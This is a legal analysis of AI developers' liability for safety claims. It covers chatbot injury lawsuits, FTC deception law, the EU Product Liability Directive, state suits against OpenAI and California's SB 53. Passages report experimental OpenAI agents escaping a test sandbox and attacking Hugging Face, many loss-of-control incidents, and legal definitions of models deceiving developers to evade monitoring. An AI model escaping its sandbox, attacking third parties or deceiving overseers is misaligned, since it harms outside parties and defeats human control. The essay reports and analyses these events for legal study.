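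Even the full passage is an admission that GPT-4 could give such advice, so OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the risk was unknown. It could more plausibly argue that it had disclosed the risk and tried to reduce it, which is evidence of care. A jury could accept both points and still find that OpenAI should have done more before selling the product to the public. Florida also alleges that OpenAI made no effort to make the public aware of ChatGPT's dangers. This allegation is hard to reconcile with Florida's use of OpenAI's published admission, unless Florida means that the public does not read technical reports.

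A developer's general knowledge of risk may not always be enough to show a failure to warn. The estates of Soelberg and his mother have sued separately, his in federal court and hers in the coordinated California proceedings. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case or pause it to wait for the state one. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that failure to warn depends on what the company knew, or should have known, about "the risk". The risk that Soelberg would attack his mother "may not be the same risk" as that of suicide. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had known of either risk, but it suggests that a broad caveat about harmful content would be weaker evidence of knowledge than a test result on delusions or suicide.

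OpenAI makes a related argument in asking the court to dismiss *Joshi*. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A caveat about criminal advice would help Joshi prove that OpenAI foresaw this general kind of misuse, but it would not show that OpenAI had identified this user as dangerous.

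The Raines cite an August 2025 system card showing that GPT-4o scored much lower in longer conversations, but Adam died that April. The card cannot by itself prove that OpenAI knew of the drop while he was alive. The Raines would need internal records showing when OpenAI first ran those tests. If OpenAI had not run them before he died, the Raines could argue that it should have.

For the same reason, a developer gains little by deleting its caveats. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents and use them to show what the developer knew. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff alleged that internal Google reports had revealed defects in LaMDA, the language model she said Character.AI was built on, and that Google employees had researched its dangers to users. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. A developer with the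 same internal research and no published caveat would have known about the dangers without warning users.

### A case where disclaimers worked

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. In 2023, journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and ChatGPT invented a complaint that accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI. In a one-page order, Judge Tracie Cason denied OpenAI's first attempt to end the case, as Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reported. But she ruled for the company in May 2025, before trial.

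OpenAI won partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, and OpenAI warned users in several places that its answers could be wrong. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. The judge also found that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault, partly because the company had worked to reduce errors and to warn users about them. Walters had also suffered no damage. OpenAI could therefore have won even with weaker disclaimers.

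The case's reasoning does not apply easily to physical injury. Defamation requires a statement that people would understand as fact, so a warning that the statement may be false bears directly on that requirement. Self-harm instructions can injure a pupil who has read that ChatGPT makes mistakes, because they are often dangerous when correct. Disclaimers should help developers more when someone relies on a wrong answer they could easily have checked, as when an adult follows a chatbot's incorrect tax advice.

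### The example claim in a US court

The pupil's lawyer would probably bring all four legal claims. The table shows how each sentence of the example safety claim could affect them if both sentences are true and the injury followed a long conversation.

| Claim | "In 1,000 single-message tests before release, the model gave no self-harm instructions." | "Longer conversations were not tested." |
|---|---|---|
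| Design defect | Some evidence that the design works for single messages | The developer has no test results for the use that led to the injury |
| Failure to warn | May reassure anyone who reads it | Discloses a gap in testing, but no known danger |
| Negligence | Shows some care before release | Shows that the developer knew it had skipped a common use |
| Misrepresentation | True, so the claim probably fails | True, so the claim probably fails |

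Accurate wording therefore gives the developer a good defense to misrepresentation but little defense to the other claims. The developer's strongest argument against those would be that the school knew about the gap and gave the chatbot to children anyway. A jury might then divide the blame between the developer and the school, as a jury did between McGee and Tesla, but few jurors would blame the pupil for not reading the system card.

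The second sentence is weaker evidence of knowledge than the caveat in Florida's complaint, because "not tested" does not mean "known to fail". But OpenAI publicly warned about long conversations in August 2025, so any large developer should have known about the risk since then. After that date, the sentence looks more like an admission that the developer left a known danger unexamined than a neutral statement about scope. Running the tests would have been safer and would have cost less than many lawsuits.

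The pupil's claim could still fail on causation. The developer may argue that the pupil would have found the same instructions elsewhere, or that the injury had other causes. Nothing in the system card helps with that dispute. The developer may also argue that the chatbot's answers are protected speech. Conway was not prepared to accept that argument at an early stage of *Garcia*, and by October 2026 the parties in *Joshi* were also arguing about it.

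### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A pupil hurt in Berlin will soon have a clearer route to compensation. Directive 2024/2853, which the EU adopted in October 2024, replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

The directive's definition of a product expressly includes software. According to its introductory text, this covers AI systems and applies whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. Free products also count if a company supplies them as part of its business. A hosted chatbot is therefore a product under the directive, so the pupil would not have to argue that point, which US courts have been considering since *Garcia*.

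Developers could still argue that a self-harm instruction is information, like the content of an e-book, which the directive's introductory text excludes. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The pupil would answer that the defect lies in software that generates such instructions for children, which is close to the distinction Conway drew in Florida. The pupil's argument seems better, since a newspaper does not compose a new column for each reader, but the court has not yet decided such a case.

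Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release and the specific needs of its intended users. A homework assistant for teenagers would therefore have to be safe for teenagers. The example claim is part of the product's presentation, so a court could consider it. However, the directive's introductory text says that warnings cannot by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a company cannot escape liability simply by listing every possible side effect. Stating that "Longer conversations were not tested" is unlikely to protect the developer any more than such a list would.

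The directive prohibits companies from excluding or limiting this liability by contract, so an "as is" clause or a $100 cap would not affect the pupil's claim. This ban is broader than the American rule in section 18 because the directive also covers damage to consumers' property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. It covers medically recognized psychological harm, which could be important in chatbot cases. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the school would have to rely on its contract for its own losses.

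The directive also helps claimants get evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In the example, the pupil could ask for the 1,000 messages, the grading records and any tests of longer conversations. If the developer refused to comply, the court would presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

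In most member states, a company can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time made the defect impossible to discover. The standard is objective, so it does not matter what the particular company knew. A developer that had tested thousands of long conversations without finding the problem could at least try this defense. A developer that wrote "Longer conversations were not tested," as in the example claim, would have a poor chance because it never looked for the problem.

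The start date will complicate claims for several years. A model released in November 2026 falls under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software, and lawyers have long disputed whether they cover it. Those rules also prohibit contractual exclusions, but they do not provide for the new disclosure orders or presumptions. If a developer substantially modifies an old model after December 9, however, the new directive treats the modified version as a new product. Developers often change their hosted models, so a pupil's lawyer would need to know which version gave the answer and when the developer last changed it.

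## When is a literally true safety claim deceptive?

The school needs a contract to sue over the example claim, and the pupil needs an injury, but US consumer protection law lets federal and state officials act against a misleading safety claim without either, even if every word of it is true. A true claim is deceptive if it is likely to give reasonable people a false belief about something that matters to their decision. The example claim probably isn't deceptive as long as readers see both of its sentences. The broad claim is more likely to be found deceptive, especially if the developer's own system card shows how little the tests covered.

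### The FTC's test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 policy statement that the FTC still applies, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any customer relied on the claim. Consumers cannot sue under section 5 themselves, but every state has a consumer protection law, and Florida's courts define deception in almost the same words as the FTC.

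What counts as reasonable depends on the audience. If a company aims a claim at children or sick people, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It expects more of trained readers, such as doctors. A minority's reading can count, as with the window advertisement, but companies are not responsible for every misunderstanding, such as the FTC's standard example of the rare person who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC would therefore judge an advertisement for a homework assistant by what parents and teenagers understand, and might judge a technical passage in a system card by what engineers understand.

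Materiality is rarely a problem in safety cases. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and so are claims about health or safety.

A literally true claim can be deceptive under the net-impression rule. The FTC looks at the whole advertisement, including its layout and pictures, and asks what message people take from it. Accurate text further down may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A half-truth is also deceptive, because what it leaves out creates a misleading impression. The FTC treats complete silence differently. In *International Harvester* (1984), it found that a tractor maker's failure to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spray from the tank was unfair but not deceptive.

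Companies also need evidence before they make a factual claim. The FTC adopted this rule in a 1972 case about a sunburn remedy, and the rule applies to implied claims as well as express ones. How much evidence a company needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that advertises a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", must have at least that support. A developer that writes "in 1,000 tests" must therefore have run 1,000 tests and have evidence for anything else reasonable readers would infer.

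A disclosure can narrow a claim but cannot contradict it. In its 2013 guidance on online advertising, the FTC told companies to put disclosures close to the claims they qualify, in plain language and in a form people will notice. It warned against putting essential disclosures behind links, particularly disclosures about health or safety. In recent orders, it has required disclosures to be "difficult to miss". A company that makes a broad promise in its trust center and links to a 200-page system card for the limits would struggle to meet this standard.

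The timing of a disclosure matters too. According to the 1983 statement, a company can break the law by attracting customers with a deceptive claim, even if those customers learn the truth before they buy.

### "Light" cigarettes and the smoking machine

Tobacco companies provided a well-known example of accurate test results that misled the public. From 1967, the FTC measured tar and nicotine with a machine that took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute. Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes in the filters of "light" cigarettes, so the machine drew in a lot of air and recorded little tar. To get their usual dose of nicotine, smokers took bigger or more frequent puffs and often covered the holes with their lips or fingers. The figures were correct for the machine, but many smokers inhaled much more tar and nicotine.

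In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had known this for decades and still marketed "light" and "low tar" cigarettes as less harmful. She prohibited them from using such terms, and an appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. The government had sued under a racketeering law and had to prove that the companies intended to defraud people, which is much harder than meeting the FTC's test for deception.

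In *Altria v. Good* (2008), the US Supreme Court let smokers in Maine sue over "light" cigarettes under state deception law, even though the companies had used an official test to measure tar. The Court rejected the argument that the FTC's policies on tar figures prevented such suits. The FTC withdrew its guidance on those figures in the same year. AI developers likewise cannot assume that a standard benchmark protects them, even if everyone in the industry uses it.

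Single-message tests share a limitation with the smoking machine, which never changed how it smoked to get more nicotine. A list of prepared messages never rephrases a request after a refusal the way a determined pupil will. But the example claim states its test conditions and the gap they leave, whereas the cigarette companies reduced the machine's results to the word "light". A closer comparison to those companies would be a developer that ran 1,000 single-message tests and then advertised its chatbot as "low-risk for teens", knowing that its safeguards weaken in long conversations.

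### Accuracy claims for AI products

Regulators have applied these rules to numerical claims about AI. The four cases below all ended in settlements, so no court has confirmed the allegations in the third column.

| Company and product | What it claimed | What officials alleged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records (Texas, 2024) | "Severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | The rate was probably inaccurate | Must define and explain its accuracy measures |
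| Evolv, weapon scanners (FTC, 2024) | Detects weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife at a school, and flagged harmless items | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition (FTC, 2025) | No racial or gender bias, trained on millions of faces | Lacked evidence on bias, used images of about 100,000 people | Needs reliable tests before making such claims |
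| Workado, detector of AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text | Needs evidence for accuracy claims, had to notify customers |

The Pieces case is the closest to a system card, because the company published a precise failure rate for a language model. Texas said that at least four major hospitals in the state were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its figure was accurate, and paid no penalty. By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below 1 in 100,000. Its graders would also have had to catch every severe error, and experts would have had to agree on which errors are severe.

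Workado got into trouble mostly because its claim was too broad. According to the FTC, the detection model was trained on academic writing, but Workado sold it for blog posts and other everyday text. A claim limited to academic writing, with a test to support it, might have been acceptable.

The FTC's action against Evolv, which sold its scanners to schools, shows that the agency protects institutional buyers too. Evolv's customers also got the right to leave their contracts early, which a chatbot buyer's contract would rarely include.

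None of these companies paid a fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first violation of section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to get refunds for customers. A company that breaks an FTC order faces fines of over $50,000 per violation. A developer's first misleading safety claim may therefore cost it little at the federal level, but after an order it would have to check its claims much more carefully.

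### Tesla's names and disclaimers

California's ruling on Tesla's driver-assistance features concerned disclaimers that were true and easy to find. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla pointed out that it told customers on its website that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

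After a five-day hearing in 2025, administrative judge Juliet Cox found both names misleading. She considered "Full Self-Driving Capability" plainly false. "Autopilot" was more ambiguous, since airline pilots supervise their autopilots too, but she concluded that Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead buyers. She recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California. The department adopted her findings that December but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. In February 2026, the department announced that it would not suspend the licenses because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. Tesla has asked a court to overturn the ruling.

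California also has a law against names that make partly automated cars sound autonomous, so the decision does not apply directly to chatbots. Its reasoning about disclaimers is still relevant, because it matches the FTC's rule that small print cannot contradict a headline. If a developer called a setting "Teen-Safe Mode", a line in the system card saying that long conversations were untested would have the same weakness as Tesla's notice about supervision.

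### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how section 5 might override state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful answers. The proposal mainly concerns companies that secretly steer their models toward goals users did not request and would not expect, such as an ideological agenda. But it also covers disclosures, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

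A company could avoid liability by being honest about its model's aims, but the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A disclosure "buried in terms of service" might not be enough, nor might a notice that customers see once if later marketing gives them the impression that the system always tries to give the best answer. The FTC does not regard hallucinations caused by technical limits as deceptive in themselves, but misstating how often they happen could be deceptive, and Texas accused Pieces of doing essentially that.

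The firm, which helps companies write comments on such proposals, expects several objections. One is that the FTC has not clearly defined terms such as "accuracy" and "objectivity", which are hard to apply to a general-purpose model that has to balance accuracy against safety and can answer the same question in different ways. Companies may also dispute that they have implicitly promised users accurate answers. They are likely to raise free speech arguments, to which the FTC would probably reply that it is only targeting misleading commercial statements. States will dispute that section 5 overrides their laws.

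This proposal could also apply to safety training, since a developer that trains its model to refuse self-harm requests is steering it away from what the user asked for. The FTC would be unlikely to object, because most users probably expect such refusals. For less obvious restrictions, a developer might want to cite its system card as a disclosure, but the proposal suggests that a document few customers read would not be enough.

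The FTC accepted comments on the proposal until July 31, 2026, and does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency reads section 5 and would not bind courts.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Two of the ten counts in its complaint deal directly with deception. One, under the state's consumer protection law, is against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The other, for fraudulent misrepresentation, is against OpenAI alone.

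In the consumer protection count, the Florida Attorney General accuses the defendants of five kinds of deception: assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe, overstating its ability to handle complex tasks, making it seem to have human characteristics, claiming that it is adequately tested for safety, and failing to warn of its dangers. Each willful violation could cost up to $10,000. "Willful" includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

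Most of the statements that Florida quotes are broad. One is the social media post "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Because of the word "helps", the post would be literally true if ChatGPT had even one useful safeguard for teenagers, but a parent is likely to take it to mean that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. Under the net-impression rule, the parent's reading is the one that counts, if it is reasonable.

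Florida also objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". This is a statement of purpose, so the state has to show that OpenAI did not really pursue it. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI promised a team working on long-term safety 20% of its computing power but gave it only 1% to 2%. A court can check these numbers against company records, but Florida took them from a *New Yorker* article and would need better evidence at trial.

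The allegation about testing is the most relevant to the broad claim. Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in one week instead of the months needed, in order to launch before Google, and that OpenAI's own safety team later called the process "squeezed". If this is true, a sentence like "Our models are rigorously tested for safety" would have been hard to defend for that model. But Florida quotes no sentence about testing in this count, so OpenAI can ask which statement promised adequate tests, who saw it and when.

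OpenAI can also point to the notice in ChatGPT that the chatbot makes mistakes. But under the FTC's rule on first contact, a notice that people see after they sign up may come too late to correct the impression that led them to sign up.

The fraud count is harder to prove. Florida says that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances, and that OpenAI knew or should have known ChatGPT was not safe for teenagers. Fraud normally requires actual knowledge or recklessness, so proving only that OpenAI should have known may not be enough.

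Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". The first phrase is another broad claim, and a regulator could ask OpenAI for evidence.

### California's suit against OpenAI

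California's case, filed on November 16, 2026, is about how OpenAI tests its models, not what ChatGPT tells users. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, and the dispute is over what the company had told the public beforehand and whether its precautions were adequate.

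The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies, left safeguards off its experimental models, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its AI agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

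The suit has two legal theories. The first is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in an ordinary fraud case, because the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. The second is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares. Nuisance does not depend on what OpenAI said, so even perfectly worded documents would not be a complete defense, but misleading promotion can help prove it. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing the danger.

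Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, the disclosure could be a half-truth even if it described each incident accurately. But the two counts may be based on different definitions of losing control or cover different periods, and OpenAI would have a good answer if it had explained that its public list was partial. Xinhua also reports that the state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, any profits from the practices, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

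OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These points matter to whether a court should order further changes, but they do little to answer the deception claim, because publishing reports later does not make earlier assurances accurate, and other labs' problems do not show what OpenAI's customers believed.

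In October 2025, after an investigation of about a year and a half, California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to restructure. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and that OpenAI would stay in California. The state's new complaint cites the competition and nuisance statutes on its first page, so the state does not seem to be suing mainly for breach of that agreement. But OpenAI made those commitments to a regulator less than nine months before the Hugging Face incident, which may make it harder to dismiss the company's public statements about safety as vague aspirations.

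OpenAI may also argue that its statements about internal testing were not advertising. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) about its public replies to critics of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The Supreme Court of California held, by four votes to three, that factual statements a company makes about its own operations to maintain sales can count as commercial speech, which has less First Amendment protection. The parties settled after the US Supreme Court declined to decide the case. A system card looks more like a scientific report than Nike's letters did, but developers publish system cards with their products, and business customers use them to choose between models. California also has a frontier AI statute that deals with such documents directly.

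### Two verdicts against Meta

No jury has yet decided whether an AI developer's safety claims were deceptive, so the closest evidence comes from a case against a social media company. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). In August, a judge added $567 million for measures to protect young users. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the verdict as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of its apps' harm to mental health, which is close to a half-truth theory.

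A second New Mexico jury considered Facebook's statements about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and enforcement of its rules, including Mark Zuckerberg's 2010 promise that Facebook would never sell users' information to anyone. In September, the jury found about 43.9 million willful violations and sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions, according to *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026).

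Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about $570 per violation. He could have imposed $5,000 per violation, or about $219.5 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Mathew relied on 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, and found that Facebook kept making its promises after employees warned that it could not keep them. He imposed the penalty despite Meta's argument that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The state's attorney general said Meta had signaled that it would appeal, so the amount could still fall.

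How a court counts violations can matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. If a Florida court counted one willful violation for each of a million ChatGPT users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. At California's lower rate, the same count would come to $5 billion for the two defendants together. Judges can award much less, as Mathew did.

These verdicts suggest that juries will punish reassuring statements that a company's own staff knew to be doubtful. They are weaker evidence about scoped claims, because both involved the same company in the same state and many of the statements were promises with no limits. A jury might be more forgiving of a developer that published its failure rates and the gaps in its tests. Meta's costs outside New Mexico were also large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) mentions an $18 billion settlement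 over children's safety, which gives state officials a reason to try the same approach with AI companies.

### The two claims under the test

The FTC would have a weak case against the developer of the school's chatbot if the developer honestly ran its 1,000 single-message tests and no others. The FTC would presume that the example claim is material because it makes an express statement about safety, but the developer's records would support it. A reader might infer that the model never gives self-harm instructions, but the second sentence, right next to the claim, limits that inference.

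The case for calling the example claim deceptive would be stronger if the developer had been selective. It might have run five sets of 1,000 messages and published only the one without failures, or chosen messages that any model would refuse. The claim would still be literally true, but readers would wrongly believe that the result was typical.

The claim can also become misleading over time. Suppose the developer tests long conversations six months after release and finds that the model often fails. "Longer conversations were not tested" remains true of the period before release, but a school that reads it now will think that nobody knows how the model behaves in long conversations. The developer should update the card or remove the sentence.

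The broad claim, "Our models are rigorously tested for safety", is harder to judge. If a court does not dismiss it as puffery, a regulator could argue that parents would reasonably expect rigorous tests to include ordinary conversations. Because the claim only implies this, the FTC might need a consumer survey like the one on window advertisements to prove that people take it that way. If they do, the developer needs evidence that its testing was what experts would consider rigorous for a chatbot that teenagers use. Testing a thousand single messages is unlikely to meet that standard.

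The table shows how the same facts could lead to different results depending on what the reader sees.

| What the reader sees | What a parent may believe | Risk of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences of the example claim | Safe in short exchanges, unknown in long ones | Low |
| Only the first sentence, in an advertisement | Does not give self-harm instructions | High |
| Only the broad claim | Tests covered normal use, and the model passed | Moderate to high |
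| The broad claim, with a link to a system card containing the example claim | The same, unless the parent follows the link | High |
| The broad claim, with "Longer conversations were not tested" beside it | Well tested, with one important gap | Low to moderate |

Making the broad claim with a link to the system card is riskier than making it alone. Regulators can compare the two public pages to show that the developer knew its tests left out a common use when it called them rigorous, whereas without the card they would have to obtain the developer's records to learn what it had tested. The developer could argue that linking to the card was honest, and a court might consider that when setting a penalty. But the FTC's guidance weighs against that argument, since the missing fact concerns safety and could be stated in five words.

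Moving those five words next to the broad claim would solve most of the problem. Some risk would remain, because "rigorously" still suggests more than 1,000 short tests, and the FTC does not allow a disclosure to contradict the claim it qualifies. The developer could avoid this risk by dropping "rigorously" and writing that it has tested its models' answers to single messages about self-harm, but not longer conversations.

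## Do US frontier AI laws make a system card binding?

US frontier AI laws make a system card only partly binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish risk information with each new frontier model, which they can do in a system card. It also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act is stricter about safety frameworks, because a large developer must follow the one it publishes. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Neither law would help the school with the example claim, because self-harm instructions are not a catastrophic risk as these laws define it.

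### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act does not apply to a company that only builds a homework app on someone else's model.

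A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The Act does not specify what the approach should be. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers therefore choose their own commitments, which the state can then enforce.

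Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report covers basic facts, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The Act expressly allows developers to include all this in a system card or model card.

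Each large developer also describes in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report, and this discretion can matter. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that the group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

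SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans apply wherever the statement appears, including in a system card, a trust center or an interview. The Act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement could still break the law.

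Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. But the Act requires only summaries of risk assessments. A developer that writes a short summary may have nothing to redact, and readers will not know what it left out.

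A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report a serious incident or breaking its own framework. The Act has no rule for counting violations. It also sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although some of its duties apply to them.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Employees responsible for managing serious safety risks can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting certain dangers or violations. Customers can't sue under SB 53 itself, but they might be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" business practices. The state's Supreme Court has allowed plaintiffs to base such claims on statutes they could not enforce directly. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing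 law, so a customer who lost money could try bringing such a claim. No court appears to have ruled on whether SB 53 can support one.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

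- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Most harms in the lawsuits against AI developers do not fit this definition. A chatbot that encouraged 100 teenagers to harm themselves in separate conversations would probably not meet it, because the injuries would not come from a single incident. A false medical answer, a biased hiring tool and a leak of private messages would usually fall outside it too. The Act also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

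The Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said at a hearing on August 10, 2026, that even the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Three of the Act's four definitions of such an incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody appears to have been hurt.

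The fourth definition is harder to apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior. OpenAI's models escaped during a cybersecurity test. The exception may not apply if OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking rather than escape. Even then, the state would have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

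### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level. OpenAI released the model on February 5, 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

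The disagreement was about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table lists each dangerous capability beside the risks it creates and the safeguards it requires. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment". This entry does not mention autonomy.

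The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", is in the column for risks. One risk is that the model could help people carry out more cyberattacks. Another is that the model could get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring, which the framework describes as a risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines that autonomy as the ability to complete, without human direction, a long series of actions, enough to carry out something like a serious cyberattack.

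OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on this reading the model did not need the safeguards.

OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk. Safeguards against misuse address the risk from human attackers, and safeguards against misalignment address the risk of a model escaping control. If a model lacks the autonomy to escape, safeguards against misalignment seem unnecessary. Under the framework, staff are also told to choose safeguards by first identifying plausible ways for harm to occur.

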